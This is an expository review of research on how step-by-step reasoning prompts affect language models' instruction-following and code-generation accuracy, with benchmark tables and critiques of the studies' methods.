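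The request was to think step by step about the constraints, with the thinking after the word "THINK" and the reply after "ANSWER". An earlier version of the paper reports per-instruction rates for 15 models. With this request, Llama 3 8B, a small chat model from 2024, fell from 75.2% to 59.0% on IFEval, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest of the 15, fell from 90.6% to 90.2%. On ComplexBench, Claude lost more than Llama (2.8 points compared with 0.9).

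Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 scored about the same on IFEval when they weren't asked to reason step by step. With the request, Claude lost 7 points and DeepSeek lost only 1, so a model's strength alone doesn't determine how much it loses. Of the 13 models with IFEval scores both with and without the request, only Mixtral, an older open model, improved.

Li and colleagues read the answers that changed and sorted them into four patterns. Reasoning helped with some structural requirements, such as valid JSON, and with unusual wording requirements, such as using the letter q six times. One prompt asked for a cover letter that ended with a given phrase and nothing more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed when it answered directly, because it put a full stop after the phrase. When it reasoned first, its reasoning included the point that nothing could follow the phrase, and it left the full stop out.

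When step-by-step reasoning made answers worse, the model planned the content but neglected a simple rule, or added something helpful that broke one. For example, it went over a word limit, used capitals in a text that had to be in lower case, or added an English explanation to a reply that had to be in another language.

Two of the published examples of harm are weaker evidence than they appear. In one, the prompt asks for an advertisement without commas and tells the model to repeat the entire request first, but the request's last sentence contains a comma. With reasoning, the model repeated the whole request, including the comma, and failed. Without reasoning, it left out the last sentence and passed. The failed response arguably followed the prompt more exactly, and it failed because the two rules conflict.

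The other example is a request for a haiku in Italian, again without commas. The haiku has none, but Li and colleagues counted the response as a failure because the reasoning above it contained commas. Elsewhere they describe scoring only the answer. If the checker often included the reasoning as well, some of the measured loss comes from the scoring. The checker can't have covered the whole response in this case, or the English reasoning would probably have failed the Italian-only rule.

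### Constraint attention

To find out why reasoning led models to neglect rules, Li and colleagues measured how much attention the models gave to the rules as they wrote. GPT-4o first marked the words in each prompt that state a constraint. Call the set of tokens in those words C. Each time the model writes a token, a_j is the share of a layer's attention that goes to token j, averaged over the layer's parallel attention units. The constraint attention of that layer is then

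(1 / |C|) × sum of a_j over all tokens j in C

which is the average share that each constraint token receives. Averaging this over the whole answer, but not over the reasoning, gives one figure for each layer. The researchers subtracted the figure with reasoning from the figure without it.

In most cases, models attended less to the constraints while writing the answer if they had reasoned first. In very small Qwen and Llama models, this drop was larger on average when reasoning made the result worse, especially in the early and middle layers. When reasoning helped, attention to the constraints often rose again as the answer began.

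Some drop in attention to the rules is inevitable, because a few hundred tokens of reasoning take up attention too. A model that restates a rule in its reasoning can also attend to that copy, which the measure doesn't count. If lost attention were the whole explanation, longer reasoning should do more harm, but the length of the reasoning had almost no relation to its effect in any model (correlations between −0.18 and 0.15). The difference between helpful and harmful cases is more informative than the drop itself. It is consistent with the idea that reasoning makes models pay less attention to the rules, but doesn't prove it.

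### Four remedies

Li and colleagues tried four ways to reduce the harm that reasoning does to instruction-following. They added worked examples with corrected reasoning to the prompt. They had the model check its answer against the rules and revise it if necessary. They asked the model beforehand whether reasoning would help. They also trained a classifier, a separate small model, to predict from the prompt whether to ask for reasoning. The table gives per-instruction rates on IFEval.

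| Model | No request | Request to reason | Examples added | Answer checked | Model decides | Classifier decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 75.2% | 59.0% | 36.8% | 65.1% | 59.0% | 69.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.6% | 57.7% | 63.4% | 74.3% | 59.7% | 68.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5% | 79.5% | 87.4% | 87.6% | 81.9% | 84.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6% | 90.2% | 89.3% | 92.1% | 90.4% | 90.4% |

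The researchers recommend the classifier as the most consistent remedy. They trained one for each model on half of the prompts, each labeled by whether reasoning had led the model to satisfy more constraints. Using it nearly always gave better scores than asking for reasoning every time. But 10 of the 13 models scored higher on IFEval with no request to reason than with the classifier. On ComplexBench, those two scores were within about a point of each other for every Claude and Llama model. The classifiers agreed with the labels 75% to 92% of the time, but reasoning seldom helped, so a classifier that always answered "no" might have done about as well.

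Having the model check its answer was more useful on IFEval, where 7 of the 13 models scored higher with the check than without a request to reason. The check takes a second call to the model, and the study doesn't show whether it would help as much after an answer written without reasoning. Weak models made their answers worse by revising them, as did most models on ComplexBench.

When models could choose whether to reason, they did so for most of the prompts where reasoning would help, but also for many where it wouldn't. Llama 3 8B scored exactly the same with this choice as when it always had to reason, so it probably chose to reason every time.

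### Reasoning models and rules in mathematics

Asking a model to reason may affect its answers differently from training it to reason. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.8% on ComplexBench with its built-in reasoning off, 69.0% with it on, and 67.0% when the prompt asked for reasoning instead. On IFEval, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.3% and the chat model DeepSeek-V3 scored 85.2%, but R1 also had other training, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

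*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MathIF, a test of how well reasoning models follow instructions. It takes mathematics problems, from school exercises to olympiad questions, and adds one, two or three constraints to each from a list of 15. The constraints set a maximum length, require a language or keyword, restrict punctuation or capitals, or fix how the reply begins or ends, and a program checks whether the reply follows them. The paper tested 23 open models on 420 prompts, and none did well. The best, Qwen3-14B, followed every constraint in 50.7% of its answers. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which is five times as large, did so in 41.4%.

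The researchers conclude that skill at reasoning conflicts with following constraints, partly because fewer answers did both than were only correct or only followed the constraints. A weak model can produce this pattern without any such conflict. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B solved 31.7% of the problems and followed all the constraints in 17.1%. If the two were independent, 5% of its answers would do both, 26% would only be correct and 12% would only follow the constraints.

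Comparing models doesn't show a conflict between solving mathematics problems and following constraints either. Qwen3-32B solved the most problems when there were no constraints, and it ranked third at following them. The three models worst at following constraints were among the four worst at mathematics.

Experiments that trained a single model further are more convincing. When Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, was trained on long examples of reasoning, its average score on mathematics tests rose from 13.6% to 23.1%, but the share of its answers that followed every constraint fell from 16.0% to 7.9%. Reinforcement learning alone, in which the model tries problems and receives a reward for right answers, raised the mathematics score to 28.4% and lowered the share following every constraint to 10.5%. Adding a small reward for marking off the reasoning properly prevented most of the loss in constraint-following,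 but it also made the gain in mathematics smaller.

Longer reasoning went with less obedience too. Hard problems call for longer reasoning and may also make rules harder to keep, so Fu and colleagues lengthened the reasoning artificially. Whenever a small model tried to stop, they added the word "Wait" and made it continue. On the same school problems, its per-instruction rate fell steadily as they went from two additions to eight. They also trained this model further with different limits on the length of its responses:

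| Longest response allowed in training | Followed every constraint | Average on mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 17.1% | 36.1% |
| 1,000 tokens | 19.0% | 28.7% |
| 2,000 tokens | 16.4% | 36.3% |
| 4,000 tokens | 16.9% | 40.0% |
| 8,000 tokens | 14.3% | 39.8% |

Instruction-following differs by 20 prompts out of 420 between the shortest and longest limits, which gives only modest support. The change in mathematics is much clearer.

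One explanation is that long reasoning puts a lot of text between the constraints and the answer. To test this, the researchers repeated the constraints just before the answer. Qwen3-32B then followed all of them in 59.3% of cases, up from 43.8%, but its accuracy fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B's accuracy fell much further, from 51.9% to 30.0%. A reminder so late apparently disrupts the solution. Answers also had to match the reference exactly to count as correct, so constraints on language or capitalization may have caused some right answers to be marked wrong.

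MathIF tests rules about the reply, and models follow rules about the reasoning itself even less often. *ReasonIF* (2025) gave models instructions about the language, format and length of their reasoning. Every open model tested followed them in less than a quarter of cases, and the models followed them less often on harder problems.

### Switching reasoning on and off in one model

Comparing two models or two prompts always changes something besides the reasoning. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, avoided this by using Qwen3's reasoning switch to run the same model on the same IFEval prompts with reasoning on and off. The checker scored only the final answer. The paper also tested four of Tencent's Hunyuan models. The table gives all-instructions rates, along with the prompts that changed from fail to pass ("helped") or from pass to fail ("hurt") when reasoning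 was on.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Helped | Hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.5% | 59.0% | 8.3% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.0% | 70.6% | 5.5% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.1% | 73.8% | 5.2% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.5% | 76.0% | 4.8% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.2% | 73.9% | 4.6% | 6.8% |
| Hunyuan-4B | 61.4% | 64.7% | 12.6% | 9.1% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 71.0% | 72.5% | 10.4% | 8.5% |

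Turning on reasoning lowered the Qwen3 models' average scores by between 0.55 and 3.52 points, but it changed whether the answer followed the prompt in 10% to 20% of cases. The drop in the average is smaller because gains and losses partly cancel out. With Qwen3-14B, reasoning corrected about 26 of the 541 answers and made about 29 others fail, so the score fell by only about three answers although about 55 had changed.

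Some of those changes might have occurred anyway, because any small edit to a prompt can change a borderline answer. The study doesn't count how many answers change for this reason, but the kinds of rule involved suggest that chance isn't the main cause.

Over all five Qwen3 models, reasoning raised compliance by 5.3 points on rules that require counting or coordination across the whole answer, but lowered it by 8.5 points on rules that a single slip can break. Senthil Kumar calls the first group Planning constraints, which include word counts, letter frequencies and a set first word for a certain paragraph. The second group, Precision constraints, includes a ban on commas, text entirely in capitals, an exact closing phrase and a reply in one language.

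The Planning and Precision groups came from the Qwen3 results, so the Qwen3 figures were bound to show a contrast. The Hunyuan models provide an independent test because their results were not used to form the groups. With reasoning on, their compliance rose by 11 to 20 points for Planning and fell by 5 to 10 points for Precision, while their overall scores stayed the same or improved. Whether reasoning helps on average may therefore depend on which rules a test contains.

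The Qwen3 results agree only in part with the cases that Li and colleagues describe. Both studies found that reasoning helps with letter counts and hurts with commas and lower case. But Li and colleagues report that reasoning helps with putting quotation marks around the answer and hurts with word limits, while the Qwen3 results show the opposite. Li and colleagues base their lists on individual examples, and a requested chain of thought may not have the same effects as trained reasoning.

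Much of the loss on Precision constraints seems to come from longer answers, which give a model more chances to break them. With reasoning on, Qwen3-1.7B's final answers were 67 words longer on average but only 16 words longer at the median, so a minority grew much longer. When Senthil Kumar compared only pairs of answers of similar length, the loss shrank from 8.5 points to about 2. That comparison leaves out 42% to 76% of the pairs, including those that reasoning changed most, so it doesn't show exactly how much of the loss is due to length.

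The models considered the constraint but didn't follow it, so overlooking it explains little of the failure. A separate model scored how closely each piece of reasoning dealt with the constraint. For Planning constraints, the score barely correlated with success (0.02), and it was highest in the 39 cases where reasoning had turned a pass into a fail.

In a last experiment, Senthil Kumar took prompts that succeeded in only one mode and copied part of the model's internal state from the successful run into the failed one. The copied state was computed while the model read the prompt, before it wrote anything. For 52% of the Precision failures but only 31% of the Planning failures, at least one such copy corrected the result. This suggests that the benefit for Planning constraints depends more on the reasoning the model writes afterwards, which the copied state doesn't include. However, the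 two groups failed in opposite modes, so the rates aren't strictly comparable.

The effect of reasoning also varies among newer models. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests simple operations on letters and strings. When the prompt contained one example, Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.90 with reasoning off and 0.82 with it on. Turning reasoning on made no difference for Gemma 4 31B.

Reasoning can also lead an agent to skip actions it needs to take before answering. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes failures that occurred only when the model directing the work reasoned first. In one, the model miscalculated in its reasoning and never called the tool that would have run the code. In another, it reasoned that an online document was inaccessible and stopped without searching for it.

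## Does asking for step-by-step reasoning raise or lower the accuracy of generated code?

Adding "think step by step" to a coding prompt usually raises or lowers the share of working programs by only a few percentage points. This is a little surprising, since writing a program seems to require more reasoning than following a formatting instruction such as avoiding commas. Some studies report large gains, but mostly when the prompt also included new help for the model, such as an example or a plan from a stronger model. To measure the effect of the request itself, an experiment has to keep the coding problem the same and add only the request.

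### One coding task in 32 versions

Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Prompt Programming on Function-Level Code Generation*, ran such an experiment on 221 Python functions from real open-source projects. One task was to convert a number of nanoseconds to a time in a fixed format. The prompt always described the task and asked for a Python function in one code block, and it could include up to five additions:

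- a request to think carefully and explain the answer step by step
- two examples of an input and the correct output
- the function's signature, which is the line that gives its name and arguments, here `def hydrate_time(nanoseconds, tz=None)`
- a list of the software packages the function can use
- a persona, which tells the model to write as a developer who follows good practice

Each addition is either present or absent, so every task has 2^5 = 32 versions, and the whole set, called CodePromptEval, has 7,072 prompts. In this full factorial design, each version with the request to reason has a counterpart that differs only in leaving it out. The researchers could therefore measure the effect of the request alone and check whether it worked better alongside another addition, such as a signature. They ran every prompt three times on GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and a Mistral model with 22 billion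 parameters, and used tests to decide whether each function worked.

Adding only a request for step-by-step reasoning made little difference to GPT-4o's accuracy. It solved 47.1% of the tasks with the request and 47.5% with the plain prompt, a difference of about three programs out of 663 (221 tasks, three runs each). The 47.1% was its lowest score across the 32 versions of the prompt. The highest was 57.5%, from a version with a signature and examples.

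Khojah and colleagues then used regression to estimate the effect of each addition, and each combination of additions, on accuracy across all the prompts. The request to reason step by step had no statistically significant effect on any of the three models. The signature raised accuracy on all three, and the examples raised it on GPT-4o and Llama.

The errors help explain why the signature mattered so much. Without one, programs often crashed because they took the wrong number of arguments or took them in the wrong order. The description of the nanosecond task omits the time zone that the function must also accept, and a model can't work that out by reasoning. Many of these tasks also depend on other code in the same project. The results therefore apply best to prompts that leave out some of what the model needs, and reasoning might help more when the description is complete.

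### The same request on older and newer models

Rudyk and colleagues repeated part of this experiment in 2026, using the same request and three pairs of older and newer models. Their final set had 195 tasks, and the table shows how many each model solved in each of three runs.

| Model | Plain prompt | Request to reason |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82, 82, 81 | 81, 81, 80 |
| GPT-4o | 84, 83, 81 | 82, 80, 81 |
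| Qwen2 7B | 71, 72, 73 | 69, 70, 70 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69, 74, 75 | 70, 75, 70 |
| Mistral 7B | 70, 65, 68 | 73, 75, 75 |
| Mistral Large | 81, 79, 78 | 79, 75, 75 |

When asked to reason step by step, Mistral Large solved two to four fewer tasks per run, and Mistral 7B solved three to ten more. GPT-4o solved at most three fewer, and its score with the plain prompt also varied by three between runs. Across all six models and three runs, 1,368 of 3,510 programs worked with the plain prompt, and 1,361 worked with the request for reasoning.

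Asking for step-by-step reasoning changed the number of tasks solved by an average of −3.8% for Mistral Large and +10.0% for Mistral 7B. The paper's figure of −13.8% for Mistral Large is the difference between these two effects, not the model's loss of accuracy. With the request, Mistral Large solved about three fewer tasks out of 195, or 1.5 percentage points, but still slightly more than Mistral 7B did. The two models also differ greatly in size (123 billion parameters against 7 billion), so the comparison can't show that the request became less useful because models got newer.

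These results may miss some of the harm from asking for step-by-step reasoning. Rudyk and colleagues removed 23 tasks because at least one reply to each had no usable code. Most of those replies contained no code, while others reached the limit of 1,024 output tokens or repeated themselves endlessly. A request to explain every step makes replies longer, so it may have caused some of these problems. A user would count such replies as failures, but the study dropped the affected tasks for every prompt.

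GPT-4o also did worse in the replication than in the original study. On the same 195 tasks, it scored 42.3% with the plain prompt, compared with 47.7% originally, and about 41% with the request for reasoning, compared with 47.2%. Rudyk and colleagues suggest that overall scores were lower because they used different Mistral models and left out the signature, but neither reason can explain a gap for the same model with the same prompts. The gap is about ten times as large as the effect of the request in the original study, so comparing one team's score for a plain prompt with another team's score for a reasoning prompt would not show the effect of the request.

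The replication also tested a longer prompt, which combined the request to reason with two correct examples and two deliberately wrong explanations. This produced 1,456 working programs, 88 more than the plain prompt. But two examples without the request to reason produced 1,443, so most of the gain probably came from the examples. GPT-4o was a partial exception. It produced 248 working programs with the plain prompt, 255 with the examples alone and 271 with the longer prompt, so the explanations may have helped it.

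### Problems that build on each other

Reasoning is more likely to help when the prompt describes the task fully and the solution takes several steps. *HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) extends the older HumanEval and MBPP tests with problems of this kind. Each prompt contains a familiar problem and a harder one that must be solved using the solution to the first. For example, the first function might list all the prefixes of a word ("a", "ab" and "abc" for "abc"), and the second might do so for every word in a list.

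The table gives pass@1 for four models, first without and then with "Let's think step by step" at the end of the prompt.

| Model | HumanEval Pro | MBPP Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.0% → 78.0% | 70.9% → 70.9% |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 73.8% → 74.4% | 71.2% → 71.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 70.1% → 72.0% | 69.8% → 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 65.9% → 71.3% | 64.8% → 64.8% |

No model did worse when asked to reason step by step, which makes this the most favourable result for a bare request, but the gains were small. Of the 164 problems in HumanEval Pro, GPT-4o solved about five more and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B about nine more. On MBPP Pro, which has more than twice as many problems, no model solved more than one extra problem.

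Yu and colleagues also looked at how GPT-4o's programs failed on HumanEval Pro. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the number of programs that ran but gave a wrong result fell from 28 to 24. Fewer programs used an undefined name, an easy mistake to make when one function has to call another.

Including an example in the prompt again raised scores more than asking for step-by-step reasoning. On MBPP Pro, one example raised GPT-4o's score from 70.9% to 80.2%, while asking for reasoning left it unchanged. On HumanEval Pro, an example raised Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's score from 70.1% to 80.5%, while asking for reasoning raised it to 72.0%.

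### Plans with the structure of a program

When a prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning without specifying a format, the model usually writes ordinary prose. Li, Li and colleagues argued in *Structured Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Code Generation* (2023) that prose is poorly suited to describing programs. A step such as "iterate through the list" doesn't show which later steps belong inside the loop. In their method, the model first writes a plan that states the inputs and outputs and uses explicit loops and branches. It then receives the plan in a second prompt, with instructions to check it for errors and write the code.

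With the March 2023 version of ChatGPT, pass@1 on HumanEval was as follows:

| Prompt | Pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Plain | 49.7% |
| Three examples with code | 52.5% |
| Three examples with prose reasoning and code | 53.3% |
| Structured plan, then code | 60.6% |

Adding prose reasoning to the examples raised the score by less than one point. The structured plan scored 7.35 points higher than prose reasoning, which the paper reports as a relative improvement of 13.79%.

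The structured method also had the advantage of a lower temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses its words. The researchers used a temperature of 0 for the structured method's final code but 0.8 for the other prompts, and a lower temperature tends to raise pass@1. A variant that kept the statement of inputs and outputs but put the rest of the plan in prose scored 55.7%. If that variant used the same temperature settings as the full method, the loops and branches account for about 5 of the 7.35 points.

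These results are now mainly of historical interest, since the model was much weaker than its successors. *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested similar plans on newer models, including GPT-5. It used six sets of Python problems to compare the plain prompt with "Let's think step by step", two kinds of short plan generated by GPT-5-Mini, and long reasoning generated by DeepSeek-R1. The table shows average pass@1 and leaves out the second kind of plan, which was modelled on the structured method and did slightly worse overall than the first.

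| Model | Plain prompt | Bare request | GPT-5-Mini's plan | DeepSeek-R1's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45.7% | 46.5% | 55.2% | 58.4% |
| GPT-5 | 59.8% | 59.1% | 61.1% | 61.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 43.6% | 44.7% | 49.8% | 53.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 56.8% | 55.1% | 58.5% | 58.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 56.9% | 52.3% | 60.0% | 59.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 60.0% | 54.3% | 61.6% | 59.9% |

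The paper swaps the first two averages for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and the table corrects this using the individual results. The bare request therefore slightly helped the two weakest models and lowered the average of the other four.

Jin and colleagues say that structured plans raised pass@1 by 5% to 12% on average. By their own overall averages, the two kinds of short plan raised it by 2.6 and 3.5 percentage points, and DeepSeek-R1's reasoning raised it by 4.8. The short plans used 200 to 700 tokens per problem, about a tenth as many as DeepSeek-R1.

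### Does the bare request harm newer coding models?

The two Qwen3-Coder models lost an average of 4.6 and 5.8 points when Jin and colleagues asked them to think step by step, the largest losses from a bare request in any of these studies. More than half of each loss comes from BigCodeBench, a set of problems that requires programs to combine functions from many software libraries. Both models fell from 31.8% to 14.2% on it. They also have identical scores on HumanEval with the request, although one model has 16 times as many parameters as the other. The matching scores may be a coincidence or a copying error.

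In another part of the study, which used problems in 12 programming languages, asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the same two models' scores by about 1 and 2 points. The average over all six models rose from 71.3% to 72.4%. A general loss of coding ability would have lowered these scores too.

Asking for reasoning can raise a model's accuracy on one test and lower it on another, and the difficulty of the test alone doesn't predict which will happen. With the bare request, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B rose from 8.6% to 21.9% on MHPP, a set of 210 difficult problems, but fell from 57.2% to 50.6% on the much easier MBPP. GPT-5 also gained on MHPP (57.1% to 61.4%) and lost on MBPP (58.0% to 55.6%). These results fit the idea that reasoning helps when a problem is hard enough to need it, but Qwen3-Coder-30B lost 6 points on MHPP and gained nearly 5 on MBPP.

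### Why a plan from another model is different

The gains from plans don't show that asking a model to reason helps, because one model wrote the plan and another wrote the code. GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 68% of the HumanEval problems with the plain prompt and 89% with a plan from GPT-5-Mini, a stronger model that had already done much of the hard work. GPT-5 had less to gain from GPT-5-Mini's plans, which raised its average by 1.2 points on the Python problems but lowered it by 2 points on the problems in 12 languages.

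Jin and colleagues tested whether it matters which model writes the plan. They had either GPT-5-Mini or a small 7-billion-parameter model fill in the same template for structured plans. On the problems in 12 languages, the six models' average score was 71.9% without a plan, 76.7% with GPT-5-Mini's plan and 69.2% with the small model's plan. The small model's plans therefore lowered the average, even though they had the recommended structure.

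They describe the value of a plan with a formula from information theory:

I(Y; C | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, C)

Here X is the problem, C is the plan and Y is the correct program. H measures uncertainty, so the formula gives how much the plan reduces uncertainty about the correct program. The researchers didn't measure this quantity and used pass@1 as a stand-in. They suggest that a bad plan increases the uncertainty, but the quantity can never be negative, because an ideal reader would ignore a useless plan. A better reading of the results is that models sometimes follow a plan they should have ignored.

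GPT-5 lost more than 4 points when it received the small model's plans, so using a cheap model to prepare prompts for an expensive one can make the results worse.

### Models that reason without being asked

For a reasoning model, a request to think step by step may be redundant. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) report in *Do Advanced Language Models Eliminate the Need for Prompt Engineering* that OpenAI advised against complex prompts for its first reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. That guidance dates from 2024 and may not match what developers recommend for their current models.

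Wang and colleagues compared o1-mini with GPT-4o on HumanEval. They asked GPT-4o for a chain of thought, then gave it back to the model along with the problem, which raised its score from 90.4% to 91.5%. OpenAI didn't allow users to make o1-mini write out its reasoning, so the researchers gave it GPT-4o's reasoning instead. Its score went from 93.9% to 94.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The experiment didn't test what happens when someone asks o1-mini to think step by step.

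The result was similar when the models translated programs from Java to Python. Writing a summary of the program first lowered GPT-4o's score from 94.7% to 94.1% and left o1-mini's at 94.3%.

Feedback from running the code helped more than any of these prompts. The AgentCoder system has a model write tests, runs the code on them, and returns the results so the model can fix its mistakes. GPT-4o scored 96.3% with it. When Wang and colleagues removed the feedback but kept the rest of AgentCoder's prompts, GPT-4o's score fell to 87.8%, below its score with the plain prompt. The same change lowered o1-mini's score from 95.1% to 89.6%.

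GPT-5, which reasons by default, is a more direct test of the bare request. In Jin and colleagues' study, its average fell by 0.7 points on the Python problems and rose by 0.6 points on the problems in 12 languages. These changes are even smaller than those Meincke and colleagues found when they asked reasoning models to think step by step about science questions.

Turning a model's built-in reasoning on or off can make a larger difference. Huang, Pang and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen3-32B in *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* and averaged the results over five runs. In BugsInPy, the third test in the table, the model must repair real bugs from open-source projects.

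| Test | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval Pro | 71.1% | 76.5% |
| MBPP Pro | 68.1% | 69.5% |
| BugsInPy | 3.5% | 7.9% |

The gain on MBPP Pro was not statistically significant. The bare request had also helped other models on HumanEval Pro but made almost no difference on MBPP Pro, so the benefit seems to depend on the problems as well as on how the reasoning starts.

Built-in reasoning also uses far more tokens than the code itself. For one HumanEval Pro problem, Qwen3-32B wrote 7,430 tokens of reasoning before a 12-line function of 103 tokens. In another experiment, Huang and colleagues turned off Qwen3-32B's own reasoning and had it write code from reasoning that four models had already produced. It was not significantly less accurate with only the first half of that reasoning than with all of it.

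Switching a model's reasoning mode on or off doesn't test whether asking for step-by-step reasoning in the prompt would help. The newest model these studies tested with that request alone was GPT-5, released in 2025. Rudyk and colleagues published their replication in 2026, but their models date from 2024 or earlier. The experiments with the request also asked for short pieces of code in a single reply, so they don't show how it affects a coding agent that can read a whole project, run tests and correct its own work.

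## Why can a request to reason spoil code that a model would otherwise get right?

A request to think step by step barely changes the average accuracy of most larger coding models, but it lowered one small model's accuracy by 15 percentage points. Researchers have proposed several causes, some with much better evidence than others. The model may reach its token limit before it finishes the code, choose a bad plan, depart from a good one, or attend less to the request as its output grows.

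### One comment, opposite effects

In *Think Less, Code Better*, Ghoshal, Basak and colleagues (2026) put the comment `# Think step by step before implementing` in front of coding problems. They tested two small code models, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B and DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, each in a base and a chat version. The models wrote one program per problem, always choosing the most likely next token, with a limit of 512 tokens. The table gives pass@1 without and then with the comment.

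| Model | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, base | 9.8% → 23.2% | 43.8% → 47.8% | 2.4% → 5.8% |
| Qwen, chat | 64.6% → 49.4% | 50.2% → 46.6% | 14.4% → 11.8% |
| DeepSeek, base | 9.1% → 6.7% | 29.8% → 27.6% | not reported |
| DeepSeek, chat | 67.7% → 65.9% | 46.4% → 45.4% | 7.9% → 6.6% |

On HumanEval, the comment led Qwen's base version to solve 22 more of the 164 problems and its chat version to solve 25 fewer. Both changes are very unlikely to be due to chance. The chat version's score dropped much less on MBPP, and its drop on LiveCodeBench was not statistically significant. None of DeepSeek's changes were statistically significant either.

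The researchers also ran larger Qwen models on HumanEval:

| Size | Base version | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 9.8% → 23.2% | 64.6% → 49.4% |
| 7 billion | 17.7% → 34.1% | 84.1% → 83.5% |
| 14 billion | 15.9% → 44.5% | 84.1% → 86.6% |

The request to reason no longer hurt the chat models at 7 billion parameters, while its benefit to the base models grew with size. Ghoshal and colleagues conclude that chat training reverses the effect of the request in small Qwen models. However, the chat models also received the problems in a chat format, while the base models received them as raw text.

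The base models' gains probably have little to do with reasoning. The 14-billion-parameter model solves only 15.9% of HumanEval, less than the 7-billion-parameter model, so its score understates its ability. *Uncertainty-Guided Chain-of-Thought for Code Generation with LLMs* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports 59.1% for the 7-billion-parameter base model with a prompt that included two examples, compared with 17.7% here. With the plain prompt, 48% of the smallest base model's answers hit the token limit without a complete block of code. The comment reduced that to 38% and shortened the average answer from 317 tokens to 253. It seems to have helped the model finish its programs, which a couple of examples would do better.

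Other base models did worse with such a comment. In experiments by Ghoshal and colleagues, CodeLlama-7B fell from 31.1% to 24.4%. They state in a footnote that this test used 50 problems, but 50 problems would give only even whole percentages. The scores match 51 and 40 out of 164, so the test probably covered all of HumanEval. Zhu and colleagues found that "Let's think step by step", also written as a comment, lowered the base version of DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B from 48.1% to 40.8%. So we can't predict the effect just from whether a model has had chat training.

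### Did the chat model run out of room?

A model that explains itself first may reach its output limit before it finishes the program. The paper's abstract gives this as the reason the small chat model did worse. On HumanEval, the comment raised the model's average answer length from 227 to 339 tokens and the number of truncated answers, all of which failed, from 2 (1.2%) to 15 (9.1%).

But truncation can account for only about a third of the loss. Without the comment, 66.7% of the untruncated answers were correct. If the 7.9% of answers that the comment pushed over the limit would otherwise have succeeded at that rate, truncation accounts for about 5 points (0.079 × 66.7) of the 15.2-point loss. Ghoshal and colleagues make the same estimate in an appendix.

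Among answers that fitted within the limit, accuracy still fell from 66.7% to 52.3%. This comparison may understate the harm, because harder problems probably produce longer answers, so truncation would tend to leave easier problems in the group with the comment.

The truncation analysis implies overall scores of 65.9% and 47.6%, but the main results give 64.6% and 49.4%. The difference is two or three programs in each case and doesn't change the conclusion.

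The explanation for the larger models is harder to check. Ghoshal and colleagues say that the 14-billion-parameter chat model wasn't harmed because 71.7% of its truncated answers still contained a complete block of code. But under their appendix's definition, an answer with a complete block doesn't count as truncated.

They suggest that the other two-thirds of the loss occurred because explanatory text competes with the code, but they didn't sort the failed programs by type, so the failures could be faulty plans, careless code or replies that the scoring script misread. Another of their results makes it less likely that reasoning is harmful in general. On half of the HumanEval problems, the small chat model solved 39 of 82 with the plain prompt, 28 with the step-by-step comment and 40 with `# Plan your solution before coding`. The particular wording seems to matter.

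The comment lengthened the answers of DeepSeek's chat version by only two tokens on average, so the model apparently didn't follow the request to reason. Its stable scores therefore don't show that reasoning is harmless to it. Ghoshal and colleagues suspect that its training examples contained mostly code, while Qwen's included more explanation, but they couldn't check this because they had no access to the training data.

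### What the layer probes show

In the same study, the researchers also examined the four small models' activations, the lists of numbers that represent each token at each layer. They trained linear probes, which are very simple classifiers, to tell from the last token's activations whether the prompt contained the step-by-step comment. The probes were right more than 90% of the time within the first four of the models' 24 or 28 layers.

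This shows that information about the comment is present early on, as expected when its words are in the prompt. A probe can detect a few extra words even if the model doesn't process them as a request to reason.

Even the probes' accuracy may be less impressive than it looks. Ghoshal and colleagues trained them on all the HumanEval and MBPP problems and don't mention holding any back for testing. That gives 1,328 prompts, counting each problem with and without the comment, and each prompt supplies 1,536 or 2,048 activations as inputs. A linear classifier with more inputs than examples can usually separate two groups perfectly even if the labels are random.

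The probes gave much the same result for the model that improved with the comment, the one that got worse and the two that hardly changed, so they can't explain why the models responded differently. The researchers conclude that a model's response depends on its training rather than on whether it registers the comment. Finding the internal cause would require changing the activations and seeing whether the program changed, much as Senthil Kumar did by copying internal states between runs.

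### Reasoning that picks the wrong algorithm

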